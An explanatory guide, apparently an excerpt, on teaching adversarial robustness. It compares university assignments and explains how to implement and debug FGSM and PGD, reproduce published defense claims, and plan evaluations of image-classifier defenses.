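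Students defended a model instead of attacking one in Dziedzic and Boenisch's (2026) course on trustworthy machine learning in Saarbrücken. Pairs had just under two weeks in June 2026 to train a model with the highest possible accuracy on both clean and adversarial images, and the staff then attacked the model. The assignment counted for 10% of the course grade, and the three best teams presented their solutions for bonus points.

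This format is easy to run for a large class, but it depends on the strength of the staff's attack. If the staff run the same code against every submission, a model that masks its gradients may score better than a more robust one. To address this, the staff could have other teams attack the best models in a second assignment. Those teams would face an unfamiliar defense with a measured robustness claim, and they could question its creators in person.

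### How the requirements compare

The table covers the nine courses with enough public detail to compare. A dash means that the course's public description leaves the point open.

| Course | Images and bound | What the student attacks | Time | Code supplied | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Idaho, 2023 | Imagenette, 1/255 to 80/255 | Own model, full access | 35 to 80 minutes of running time | Data loader; library attacks allowed | 40 marks for the classifier, 60 for attacks |
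| University of Illinois, 2023 | Imagenette, – | Pretrained model, full access | – | Tutorial code | Up to 60 points of extra credit |
| Adversarial AI Course | – | Neural networks | 2 to 3 hours | Notebooks | – |
| National Taiwan University, 2023 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Hidden model, possibly defended | About two weeks | Sample code | 4 points accuracy, 4 report, 2 code |
| National Taiwan University, 2024 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Five models from a known list, possibly defended | – | None; any package allowed | Half accuracy, half report |
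| Swarthmore, 2026 | – | – | Six days per weekly lab | – | All labs together 30% of the course |
| Princeton, 2026 | – | Small network, then protected by PatchGuard | – | Most of it | – |
| Negrevergne and Vérine | CIFAR-10, – | Own model, full access | One week, then an open stage | – | Presentation and report |
| Dziedzic and Boenisch, 2026 | – | Nothing; staff attack the student's model | Just under two weeks | – | 10% of the course |

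Students in most of these courses could add the missing step without new equipment or much new teaching, because they already have the attacks and often a defense. They lack time, a published number to test, and an instruction to attack again once they know how the defense works.

### Material for self-study

Google's *Self-study course in evaluating adversarial robustness*, by Carlini and Alexey Kurakin, gives students defenses to break. The course contains 24 rewritten defenses from the research literature, according to a benchmark paper by Carlini and colleagues. They compare the experience to capture-the-flag contests, in which computer security students solve puzzles to find a hidden piece of text.

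The rewritten code spares students much work that has little to do with robustness. Carlini and colleagues could not get most of the original research code they tried for their benchmark to run within a few hours, often because it needed libraries that were years out of date. In the self-study version, a student can read the whole defense and start looking for where it might fail.

The simplification also gives students less practice at finding the weakness, which in original code may sit among a thousand unrelated lines. A student who has broken only simplified defenses may not manage to break an original one. AI agents have shown a similar gap, with much higher success rates on the rewritten defenses than on original code. Still, the 24 aren't all trivial, since the strongest agent in the 2025 benchmark failed to break six of them.

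Students may also be able to look up the answer. Some of the benchmark's defenses have published breaks, and the course has been public since 2020. An instructor who assigns one of its defenses should therefore grade the explanation at least as heavily as the accuracy figure, or change a detail of the defense so that a copied attack no longer works.

The University of Chicago's XLab has published a more guided alternative, the AI Security Guide, which pairs readable summaries of papers with coding exercises. The part on image classifiers covers FGSM, PGD and several other attacks, then how to measure robustness on CIFAR-10. In one exercise, students explore why a defense that relies on obfuscated gradients fails. This part also covers defensive distillation, an early defense that trains a network on another network's output probabilities. Unlike the Google course, the guide is mostly about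 language models.

*Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020) shows an expert breaking a defense that was due to appear at CCS, a leading security conference. Carlini started recording his terminal before he opened the defense's code, and the session took between two and two and a half hours. He explained that his usual short papers were not very useful for teaching. The recording keeps the steps that a finished paper leaves out, so it makes a good companion to the assignment. It is a poor guide to how long a student will need, because Carlini had been breaking defenses for years.

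### Evidence on what students learn

Assignment sheets show what instructors want students to learn, but not whether students learn it. The XLab guide expects students to develop an intuition for which defenses will last. This is plausible and matches the experience of people who do this work, but the expectation still needs to be tested.

The closest measurement comes from *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung et al., 2026), though its exercise was different. The researchers built two capture-the-flag challenges about data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from. In the harder one, students fed a bakery's chatbot misleading messages until it confused one product with another. Fifteen students at Carnegie Mellon University tried both challenges, with 15 minutes for each, and rated their agreement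 with four statements before and after.

Afterward, more of them agreed that such challenges are a good way to learn subjects like machine learning, and more saw a connection between machine learning and security. Agreement that the challenges are good for learning security fell slightly from a high level. Interest in machine learning did not change, so the paper's conclusion that the format effectively engages interest seems too strong.

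The participants volunteered in response to a poster seeking security or capture-the-flag enthusiasts, and each received $50. About 93% had played capture-the-flag contests before. There was no comparison group, and the survey recorded opinions, not skill. Students who said they learned something may be right, but the study doesn't show whether they could now attack a model they had not seen. Only eight of the fifteen thought 15 minutes was enough for the harder challenge, so even a prepared puzzle may need more time than its designers expect.

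Kakkad and colleagues also surveyed twelve professionals. Those with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, but a machine learning background was not associated with more concern. If that held in a larger group, it would be a reason to teach attacks in machine learning courses as well as security courses. The survey can't settle this because it had only twelve participants and made six comparisons.

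For now, the case for breaking defenses as coursework rests mainly on instructors' experience and the history of failed evaluations. An instructor could test it without much difficulty by having half a class write standard attacks and the other half break a simplified defense, then giving everyone the same unfamiliar defense a few weeks later. The defense's accuracy under each student's attack would be an objective score. A second test could count how many students find a known flaw in a short robustness evaluation, which is closer to what most of them will need to do in later work.

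### Which systems students may attack

Swarthmore has the clearest rule. Students may not use any technique from the course on a system, model or dataset unless they own it or have explicit written permission to test it. The labs run on the college's infrastructure or on models and data that the course provides. The syllabus warns that unauthorized testing of live services, including public interfaces to language models, can violate the services' terms and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorized computer access.

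Breaking a published image defense seldom comes near that line, because students can download the model and run it on their own machines. Research code often has an open-source license, which gives written permission to run and modify it. Permission is less clear when code has no license, and Swarthmore students who are unsure must ask before running an experiment. Testing the finished images on a commercial photo service comes closer to the line, even when the student only wants to see whether they also fool that service's model.

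Rules on plagiarism can cause more trouble than rules on hacking. Swarthmore students may not use or even look at code they find online, with exceptions for code from the instructor or textbook and work with an assigned partner. An assignment to break a published defense can't work under that rule unless the instructor hands out the defense and any attack library. Idaho's course instead recommends library attacks and posts solutions from an earlier year for reference. Either approach can work, but students need to know before they start whether running AutoAttack counts as cheating.

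National Taiwan University's 2023 homework, which was run as a contest, limited students to approved substitute models. Students could not share their choice of models or their attack methods, and the rules also banned attacks on JudgeBoi, the server that scored the submissions. Students who broke the rules on data, models or sharing lost 10% of their final grade.

Instructors can also choose a target that makes misuse pointless. In Princeton's language-model notebook, the forbidden text is a meaningless string that the staff made up, so a successful attack produces nothing harmful. Kakkad and colleagues set their challenges in an invented bakery and ran them as a local web application. The student plays a bribed employee sabotaging a rival's cookie sales. This story is harmless in a puzzle but seems inconsistent with a rule about written permission.

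## Implementing FGSM and PGD and testing the code

Students need working implementations of FGSM and PGD before attacking any defense. Both programs are short, and both can compute the wrong thing without raising an error. A bug usually leaves the model's accuracy too high, just as a good defense would. Students should therefore test their code on an undefended network, where a correct PGD almost always succeeds and a failure suggests a bug in the code.

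### The two formulas

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It fits on one line:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, an array of color values between 0 and 1, and x′ is the altered image. The correct label is y, and the network's weights are θ. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. Each entry of the gradient ∇ₓL measures how fast the loss rises as the corresponding color value increases. The sign function replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0, so every color value with a nonzero entry moves by exactly ε.

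A program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image using one forward and one backward pass through the network, as in training. The attack then keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower the loss on fixed images.

FGSM and PGD can ignore the size of each gradient entry and use only its sign because the ℓ∞ bound lets every color value change by up to ε, and changing one value by less doesn't allow a larger change to another. If the loss were linear, the best attack would change every value by the full ε.

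PGD repeats a smaller version of the same step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The image after t steps is xₜ, and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which moves a point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. As a program, the attack runs as follows:

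1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every color value of the original image, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Run the current image through the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
3. Add α to each color value whose gradient entry is positive, and subtract α where the entry is negative.
4. Project onto the ε-ball, the set of all images within ε of the original. Under an ℓ∞ bound, this means clipping each value to at most ε above or below its original value.
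5. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1, so that the result is still a valid picture.
6. If the network now mislabels the image, save it. Go back to step 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.
7. Restart from a new random point as often as time allows, and count the image as fooled if any run fooled it.

Under an ℓ2 bound, the third step moves along the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and the projection shrinks the total perturbation to length ε if it is longer.

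### Two worked examples

A linear classifier with two labels computes the score w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b and chooses the first label when the score is positive. For an image whose correct label is the first, the score is the margin by which the correct label wins. FGSM lowers this margin by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). With 3,072 inputs and a mean absolute weight of 0.01, the sum is 30.72, so ε = 8/255 lowers the margin by about 0.96.

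An image with a margin of 0.5 ends at −0.46 and is misclassified, while one with a margin of 1.5 ends at 0.54 and keeps its label. No other attack within the bound can lower the margin further, because each pixel can lower it by at most ε times the absolute value of that pixel's weight. PGD with enough steps reaches the same point more slowly. The margin drops a little less if some pixels are already so close to 0 or 1 that clipping limits their change.

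Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the linear case on a classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered by FGSM with ε = 0.25.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version did not lie in the same linear piece of a network, and that the network was less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. A gradient computed at the original image can therefore become inaccurate well before the attack has moved by ε.

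FGSM can miss adversarial examples that lie within the bound, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the input is a single number, δ is the change to it, the bound is ε = 1, and the margin is (δ − 0.4)² − 0.04. The model is wrong when the margin is negative, which happens only for δ between 0.2 and 0.6. At δ = 0 the margin is 0.12, and it falls as δ increases from there. FGSM therefore jumps past every adversarial example to δ = 1, where the margin is 0.32, larger than at the original input.

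Starting from δ = 0 with a step size of 0.1, PGD reaches margins of 0.05, 0 and −0.03, so it succeeds at the third step. The fourth step takes it to δ = 0.4, where the margin is lowest, and it stays there because the gradient is zero.

### Step size, steps and restarts

The same example shows how PGD fails with bad settings. With a step size of 0.001, PGD reaches only δ = 0.1 after 100 steps and finds no adversarial example. With a step size of 0.7, it alternates forever between δ = 0.7, where the margin is 0.05, and δ = 0. A random start can also make a short run fail. Starting from δ = −1 with a step size of 0.1, PGD needs thirteen steps to get inside the gap.

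For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, with a step size of 2 and either 7 or 20 steps. For MNIST they used ε = 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, with 40 steps of 0.01. In both cases the steps add up to more than ε. In the *Week 3* notes for a systems security course, Li instead recommends a step of at most ε divided by the number of steps, so the steps add up to at most ε. A pixel that starts at ε below its original value can then get no higher than that value, even if every step pushes it upward. For a pixel to be able to cross the whole allowed range from any start, the steps must add up to at least 2ε. Twenty steps of ε/4 add up to 5ε and are a reasonable first setting for coursework.

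No fixed number of steps is always enough. Carlini and colleagues expect attacks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 and a step size of 1/255 to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they mention a case that took a million. They advise doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack improves. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test that needs no second run. The program records the best loss so far after every step, and if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement, the attack has not converged.

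Mądry and colleagues measured how much extra steps and starts strengthen an attack on an MNIST network they had adversarially trained. The middle column is the number of gradients the attack computes for each image.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
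| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The slowest attack takes 2,000 times as much computation as FGSM and lowers accuracy by a further 6.3 points. Students will rarely need it on an undefended network, since a single run usually fools the network on nearly every image. If they do use restarts, they can save time by attacking only the images that the network still labels correctly. They must also combine the runs image by image, counting an image as misclassified if any run succeeds on it. If one run succeeds on images A and B out of four, and a second succeeds on B and C, each run alone leaves 50% accuracy, but together they leave 25%.

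A fixed step size is preferable for a first assignment because it leaves one less thing to go wrong, though it is not the best choice in general. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks, and none of those that ranked first used a fixed step size.

### Common bugs

Some bugs are easy to explain and leave clear signs, as in the table.

| Bug | What it does to the attack | How it shows |
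|---|---|---|
| ε = 8 with images scaled from 0 to 1 | Any pixel can take any value | Accuracy near zero, but the altered pictures are unrecognizable |
| ε = 8/255 with images scaled from 0 to 255 | Each value moves by 0.03 of a level | Accuracy barely changes |
| Wrong sign | The attack lowers the loss | Accuracy rises above clean accuracy |
| Projection around the latest image, not the original | The change grows with every step | The largest pixel change exceeds ε |
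| Training mode left on | The network behaves differently from run to run | Clean accuracy differs before and after the attack |

The first bug is easy to make when copying settings from Mądry and colleagues, who state theirs for CIFAR-10 on the larger scale. The wrong sign often comes from the formula for targeted attacks, which has a minus where the untargeted formula has a plus because targeted attacks lower the loss for the label the attacker wants.

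The last row involves dropout, which switches off random units during training, and batch normalization, which rescales each layer's values using the other images in the batch. In training mode, batch normalization also updates its stored averages at every forward pass, so a 20-step attack changes the model 20 times. In PyTorch, calling the model's "eval" function prevents the problems with both components.

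Normalization causes more confusion than any of these. Most networks expect inputs with the mean subtracted and the result divided by the standard deviation, and many programs do this while loading the data. If students then attack the loaded images, ε is in the wrong units. CIFAR-10 pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so changing a normalized pixel by 8/255 changes the original by only about 2/255, and the attack looks weak.

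Clipping those images to the range from 0 to 1 does worse damage, because every value below the mean becomes the mean. Accuracy then collapses for a reason unrelated to adversarial examples. Students can avoid both problems by making normalization the first layer of the model, so that the attack handles only unnormalized pixel values. Li's demonstration code shows no normalization. It also loads the standard pretrained ResNet-18 as a CIFAR-10 model, but that network classifies images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so its accuracy on CIFAR-10 labels would be close to zero before any attack.

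Another frequent mistake is to compute the loss on probabilities. PyTorch's cross-entropy function takes the network's raw scores and converts them to probabilities itself. If the network already ends in a softmax layer, which does the same conversion, the program converts twice. On images that the network labels confidently, the gradient then shrinks until rounding errors determine its sign or it becomes exactly zero, so the attack works only on images the network is unsure about. Students can detect this by counting the gradient entries that are exactly zero.

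Under an ℓ∞ bound, clipping to valid pixels and projecting can be done in either order as long as the original image lies between 0 and 1, though handouts sometimes warn against clipping first. Both operations clip each value to an interval, and both intervals contain the original value. The order matters when the original lies outside that range, as normalized images do, because the later operation overrides the earlier one. Under an ℓ2 bound, the two orders give slightly different images, both permitted. Clipping last is sensible because it removes rounding errors that would otherwise leave a pixel at, say, 1.0000001.

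Li's ℓ2 projection has a different flaw, which appears only when students use it on several images at once. It computes one ℓ2 norm for the whole batch instead of one for each image. For 100 images with perturbations of equal size, it would limit the combined norm to ε, so each image's perturbation could have a norm of at most ε/10.

A final bug is returning the last point PGD reaches, even if an earlier one succeeded. With a step of 0.5, PGD on the one-dimensional example moves to δ = 0.5, where it succeeds, then back to 0, and so on. After any even number of steps it is back at the original input, so the program reports that the attack failed. Pintor and colleagues found this bug in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. Li's code has it too. The sixth step of the procedure above prevents it.

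### Checks that a correct attack passes

Students can test the code before loading a network. In the linear example, with every pixel at 0.5 and every weight at 0.01 or −0.01, both attacks should lower the margin by 0.964. In the one-dimensional example, FGSM should fail and PGD should succeed at the third step.

The simplest check on a real network is to set ε to zero. Accuracy must then equal clean accuracy exactly, and if it doesn't, the program is clipping normalized images or leaving the model in training mode. After every attack, the program should confirm that no pixel has changed by more than ε and that all values lie between 0 and 1, with a small tolerance for rounding.

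Random noise of the same size as the FGSM perturbation is a useful comparison because it seldom fools an undefended network. If FGSM does no better than the noise, the program probably has the wrong gradient.

Students should next run the checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend for any robustness evaluation. Accuracy under PGD should fall as ε grows and reach zero when ε is 1, because the attack can then produce any image. It should be no higher than accuracy under FGSM, and adding steps should not raise it. A single plot of accuracy under FGSM and PGD at about eight values of ε covers most of these checks. Students should increase the step size with ε. With 20 steps of 2/255, no pixel can move more than 40/255 from where it starts, so raising ε to 1 would do little except spread out the random starting points.

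These checks apply to a whole test set, and small exceptions occur. FGSM can occasionally fool the model on an image where PGD fails, and random starts can shift the result by a few images. On 1,000 images, a rise of 0.2 points is only two images and is not a concern.

The check on ε is unreliable for FGSM. In the one-dimensional example, FGSM succeeds when ε is between 0.2 and 0.6 and fails when it is larger, so the model's accuracy can rise with ε even when the code is correct. Accuracy also doesn't have to reach zero. Cinà and colleagues ran FGSM on CIFAR-10 models with no limit on the size of the change, and it fooled 97.6% of images, while the best PGD implementation fooled all of them. They also scored each attack from 0 to 100 on how close it came to the smallest successful change any attack found. FGSM scored 62.9, and Foolbox's version of PGD without a random start scored 94.6.

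Published code has failed these checks. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* (Carlini, 2019) examines a platform that re-implements many attacks and defenses. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, DEEPSEC's FGSM fooled the model on 30.4% of images, while Carlini's version fooled the same model on 66%. DEEPSEC's PGD succeeded on 82.4%, compared with 100% in earlier work. One attack also succeeded less often with a bound of 0.6 than with 0.2, which is impossible for a correct attack that uses the larger bound well.

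When Carlini ran the platform's FGSM 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Plain FGSM makes no random choices, so it should give the same figure every time on a fixed model and fixed images. A student who sees such variation should find its source before going on.

The platform also calculated success rates over different sets of images, which made a weaker attack look better than a stronger one. Against an adversarially trained model, it reported a 39% success rate for the weaker attack, based on only 134 of the 1,000 images (about 52 successes), and 16.3% for the stronger attack, based on all 1,000 (163 successes). Students who report the share of images fooled should choose one set of images first and use it for every attack.

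If code that has passed all of this later fails the same checks on a defended model, the defense may be masking its gradients.

### Comparing with a library

Students can check their FGSM and PGD code against an existing library, and one library is enough. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents ART, a free Python library of attacks and defenses. *Foolbox* (2017) introduced another Python library for testing robustness, and SecML-Torch is a newer option for PyTorch.

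The comparison works only if both programs use the same model, images, ε and loss. Students should start with FGSM because it has no other settings. Cinà and colleagues found that five libraries, including Foolbox and ART, gave similar results for FGSM on CIFAR-10, so a student whose result differs probably has a bug. The two programs' altered images should match at every pixel except a few where the gradient is almost zero. For PGD, students should also match the step size and the number of steps and turn off the random start in both programs. If the results differ, comparing the images after a single step usually locates the fault.

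Results differ more between libraries for more complicated attacks. Cinà and colleagues tested several versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On CIFAR-10 under an ℓ1 bound, which limits the sum of all pixel changes, the original code scored 90.9 out of 100 and ART's scored 26. They traced the gap to ART's default of five random starts, where the original made one. ART's version used up the computing budget before it had tried smaller changes. On ImageNet under an ℓ∞ bound, the original scored 39.1 and another library's version scored 97. Those two versions used different loss functions. Neither gap came from a coding error, but a student who accepted the defaults would have drawn the wrong conclusion about a model.

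Although libraries provide FGSM and PGD, it is useful for students to write their own. Carlini considers independent re-implementations extremely valuable for confirming published results, provided that their creators compare them with existing code. The platform's creators had not made that comparison, although correct versions were freely available. Attacking a published defense also usually means changing the loss, replacing part of the backward pass or averaging over many gradients, which is much easier for students to do in thirty lines they wrote themselves than inside a library.

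## Choosing a defense and reproducing its claim

Students whose FGSM and PGD code passes its checks on an undefended network can move on to a defended one. If they choose a poor target, they can spend the whole project without attacking anything, usually because the defense's code is too old to run. Choosing a target and reproducing the paper's result are therefore part of the work, and an instructor can reasonably give marks for both.

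### What makes a good target

A good target has a stated threat model, code that runs, released weights, a model small enough for one graphics processor (GPU), and a mechanism that a student can describe in a paragraph.

The threat model needs numbers, as in this complete claim from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*: 90% accuracy under an ℓ∞ bound of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. The bound must also be small enough that the correct label stays the same. One defense, based on a sparse Fourier transform, was claimed to keep over 75% accuracy on MNIST after an attacker changes 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues point out that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people relabel a digit, so with 55 changed it would be hard to say which of the model's answers were wrong.

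If a defense's weights were not released, students must train the model themselves. Croce and Hein did this for some of their targets using the authors' code, but retraining takes computing time and produces a different model from the one in the paper. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues ask authors to release the exact model they evaluated, along with a one-line script that runs the whole defense on an input. A repository with such a script is a good choice for a first project.

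A rough calculation shows whether an attack will finish in time. Attacking 1,000 images with 250 PGD steps from three random starts takes 750,000 gradient computations, the same number as 15 training passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the ensemble diversity defense, reports that training a plain ensemble of five small networks took 204 seconds per pass. At that speed, the attack would take less than an hour.

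Other defenses are far slower. *ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a defense that randomly deletes pixels and rebuilds the image from the rest. The slowest of its three rebuilding methods, nuclear norm minimization, takes about a second per image. An attack with 200 steps and 40 gradients per step would need 8,000 rebuilds per picture, which would take about three months for 1,000 pictures processed one at a time. Students should choose the fastest method because its published robust accuracy is almost the same (51.9% versus 52.8%).

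The description of the mechanism should focus on what the model does with a new image. One of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked comes with a lot of theory and a new training loss, but its classifier only computes a list of features and picks the nearest of several fixed points, one for each class. The ensemble diversity defense trains three networks together and rewards them for differing in how they spread probability over the wrong labels, so that an image that fools one is less likely to fool the others. At test time, the program averages the three outputs. This step is deterministic and differentiable, so the student's first hypothesis can be that ordinary PGD will work.

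Students should also check that the defense they choose isn't just another version of adversarial training. There are dozens, and Carlini and colleagues explain in their benchmark paper that many differ only in training details that don't affect an evaluation.

### Published breaks, open questions and rewrites

If a defense already has a published break, the student and instructor can compare the final accuracy with a known result. But students can also find the answer online. For example, Tramèr and colleagues released the code for all of their attacks.

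Their paper also suggests a way around this, because the section on each defense ends with exercises. For EMPIR, an ensemble that includes low-precision networks, they reduced accuracy to 1.5% at ε = 0.031, then asked whether a better loss function could bring it to zero and what would happen at ε = 4/255. An instructor can hand out the published attack and grade the exercise. The instructor can also assign a version the attackers didn't test, such as ME-Net with Soft-Impute, its third rebuilding method. This kind of target suits advanced undergraduates and master's students with four to six weeks.

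Whether a defense without a published break works is an open research question. Few people write up the break of a single defense, so the lack of one is only weak evidence that the defense works. But the defense may be sound, and a student could spend a term lowering its accuracy by two points. Such a defense suits graduate students who have a full term and an advisor who has broken defenses before, and their grade shouldn't depend on breaking it.

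Existing re-tests can help with the search. Croce and Hein list the accuracy of models from 35 defenses under AutoAttack, and a large drop from the published figure suggests that the original evaluation was weak. AutoAttack may also have missed some weaknesses. It only partly succeeded on two of the four defenses that Tramèr and colleagues also attacked, and their own attacks broke both completely. The RobustBench leaderboards by Croce and colleagues give each model's architecture, conference and, where available, the identifier for downloading its weights. These models are easy to load, but they have already been tested with AutoAttack, so their reported accuracy is less likely to be greatly overstated.

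Students can start attacking a homework-style rewrite, like those in Google's self-study course, on the first afternoon. This makes it the best choice for a first course or for any assignment of one or two weeks. But students get no practice reading research code, and a rewrite may contain mistakes that the original doesn't. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a comparison of attacks and defenses, used the defenses' original code and weights to avoid implementation errors like those in DEEPSEC. Carlini and colleagues similarly warn that breaking one of their benchmark's implementations does not definitively break the defense, because they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings. A student who breaks a rewrite should claim to have broken only the rewrite.

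### Turning an abstract into a testable claim

Tramèr and colleagues include a table showing which of six attack strategies they used against each defense. ME-Net and two others have four marks each, while ensemble diversity and Mixup Inference have only one. The mark for ensemble diversity means trying different optimization methods and settings, so students who can write PGD already have most of the tools they need. The table doesn't include the accuracy figures, which students have to find in the text and in the original papers.

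An abstract rarely gives enough detail to reproduce a defense's claim. Pang and colleagues say in their abstract that their method improves robustness while keeping its accuracy on normal images, but they don't name a dataset or give a perturbation bound or any figures. Yang and colleagues name four datasets in theirs but give no bound or accuracy. The table shows what a student can find in the experiments sections.

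| Part of the claim | Ensemble diversity | ME-Net with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 |
| Norm and ε | ℓ∞, 0.01 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
| Images attacked | Number not stated with the result | Whole dataset |
| Model | Three ResNet-20 networks, α = 2, β = 0.5 | ResNet-18, nuclear norm minimization |
| Attack | PGD, 10 steps of 0.001 | PGD with BPDA, 1,000 steps of 2/255 |
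| Clean accuracy | 93.4% | 85.5% |
| Accuracy under the attack | 48.4% | 52.8% |
| Comparison model | 23.4%, plain ensemble | 45.0%, adversarial training alone |

In the ensemble diversity column, α and β are the weights of the two extra training terms. The bound of 0.01 is about two and a half levels per pixel, so an attack at 8/255 wouldn't test this claim. The last row shows how much of the robustness each paper credits to its own idea, which is 25 points for ensemble diversity and about 8 for ME-Net.

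Students should look for the lowest accuracy reported at the stated bound, because an attacker can use whichever attack works best. Pang and colleagues also ran the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start, and accuracy fell to 46.6%. By their own results, robust accuracy is therefore at most 46.6%, although Tramèr and colleagues quote 48.4%.

Figures that appear side by side may also describe different models. In Yang and colleagues' table comparing the three rebuilding methods, the row for nuclear norm minimization lists 94.8% clean accuracy and 52.8% white-box accuracy. Judging by their other tables, the clean figure belongs to the model without adversarial training, whose white-box accuracy is 40.8%, and the white-box figure belongs to the adversarially trained model, whose clean accuracy is 85.5%.

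Even specialists can compare accuracies measured under different attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found it suspicious that the ensemble was more robust than an adversarially trained model at ε = 0.02, by 30.4% to 27.8%. In the original tables, 30.4% is the ensemble's accuracy under PGD, while 27.8% is the adversarially trained model's accuracy under BIM. The ensemble leads by 31.0% to 27.8% when both face BIM, but trails by 30.4% to 32.8% when both face PGD. They were right to be suspicious of the defense, but this comparison is weaker evidence than it looks.

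Pang and colleagues measured 48.4% with one attack, and anyone with the model can repeat that measurement. Readers will also take the figure as a prediction that other white-box attackers limited to 0.01 can't do much better, and testing that prediction requires a stronger attack.

### Repeating the paper's own attack

Before trying a stronger attack, students should measure clean accuracy and then run the paper's own attack with its original settings. If both results match the paper's, a later drop in accuracy must come from whatever the student changed.

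Tramèr and colleagues did this with ME-Net. They first ran a version of the paper's BPDA attack against two models that use the fastest rebuilding method. The attack reduced accuracy to 35% on the model with standard training and 50% on the adversarially trained one, consistent with the published results. They then averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions at each step, and accuracy fell to 15% and 32%. Because they had reproduced the original results first, they could attribute the drop to the averaging.

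For ensemble diversity, they started from the original evaluation code and weights, so they could attribute the first drop, from 48% to 26%, to the step size alone. The original ten steps of ε/10 add up to ε, which probably explains why BIM was a stronger attack than PGD in the original paper. BIM starts at the original image and can reach the edge of the range in either direction, while PGD's random start leaves many pixels too far from the edge they need to reach. More steps and three random starts brought accuracy down to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves back toward the original, then cut accuracy to 5% and, after repeated runs, to zero.

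The student's figure doesn't have to match the published one exactly. If the student attacks 1,000 random test images and the true figure is 48%, sampling error alone can shift the result by about three points either way. With 100 images, the shift can be ten points.

A larger gap needs an explanation. If clean accuracy doesn't match the paper's, the student should check the model loading and preprocessing before attacking. If clean accuracy matches but robust accuracy is higher than published, the student's attack is weaker than the paper's and needs fixing.

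If a student measures lower robust accuracy than the paper reports, the student's PGD may be better than the paper's. In one paper on a detector, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss function and over 32% with another, although the two success rates usually differ by a few points at most. Tramèr and colleagues found the reason in the code, which used the raw gradient instead of its sign. The paper didn't define PGD, so anyone who implemented the standard version would have obtained different results.

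Reading the code can also show which attack the authors ran. The main text of the Mixup Inference paper describes an attack that averages several finished adversarial examples, while its appendix describes one that averages gradients. The source code showed that the authors had used the first. Writing to the authors can also help. The Mixup Inference team advised Tramèr and colleagues on which version to test, and the detector's creators confirmed that they had left out the sign on purpose.

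If none of this closes the gap, the student can conclude only that they couldn't reproduce the figure with these weights, library versions and settings, not that the paper is wrong. The student can still attack the model and report the drop from their own baseline, but the result applies only to that copy of the model. In a short course, it is better to set a date in advance for switching to a backup target.

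### Getting old code to run

Carlini and colleagues selected 211 varied defense papers with public code for their benchmark and spent a few hours trying to run each one. They could reproduce only 46. Most of the failures came from outdated libraries, such as TensorFlow 0.11, and from missing instructions for installing the software or training a model. They stress that they are not calling the other papers incorrect.

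That is a success rate of 22%, so a student who picks three such papers at random has about an even chance of getting at least one to run. Students have less experience than the benchmark's creators, but they can spend longer on a single paper and ask its authors for help. Newer code is probably safer, since Tramèr and colleagues evaluated all thirteen of their targets soon after publication.

Instructors can remove most of this risk by preparing a list of working targets before the course starts. At the same rate, finding six from scratch would mean trying about 27 papers, which would take roughly 80 hours at three hours each. Starting from the benchmark's public collection of 51 working implementations is quicker, though instructors may want to leave out the 16 that use TensorFlow 1.

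For each target, the instructor can package the original code in a container, which stores a program with the exact library versions it needs, and keep a copy of the weights on the course's server. The package should include the perturbation bound, a fixed set of 1,000 test images, and a function that takes images and returns class scores. Students still have to read the research code to find the weakness, but they don't have to spend a week installing it.

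The instructor should also run the paper's attack on every target, record both accuracies, and time a run on the kind of GPU the students will use. A teaching assistant who hasn't seen the code can then follow the instructions on a clean machine to find missing steps. The instructor should drop any target whose figures don't match the paper's, unless the mismatch is itself the exercise.

At least one target should be a defense that has held up against attacks, such as a standard adversarially trained network, and the students shouldn't know which one it is. If they know that every defense on the list is broken, they never have to decide whether they have tried hard enough to stop.

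## Recognizing gradient masking

When a student's copy of a defense matches the published robust accuracy, PGD is failing on a large share of the test images. Either those images have no adversarial examples within the bound, or they do and PGD doesn't find them by following the gradient.

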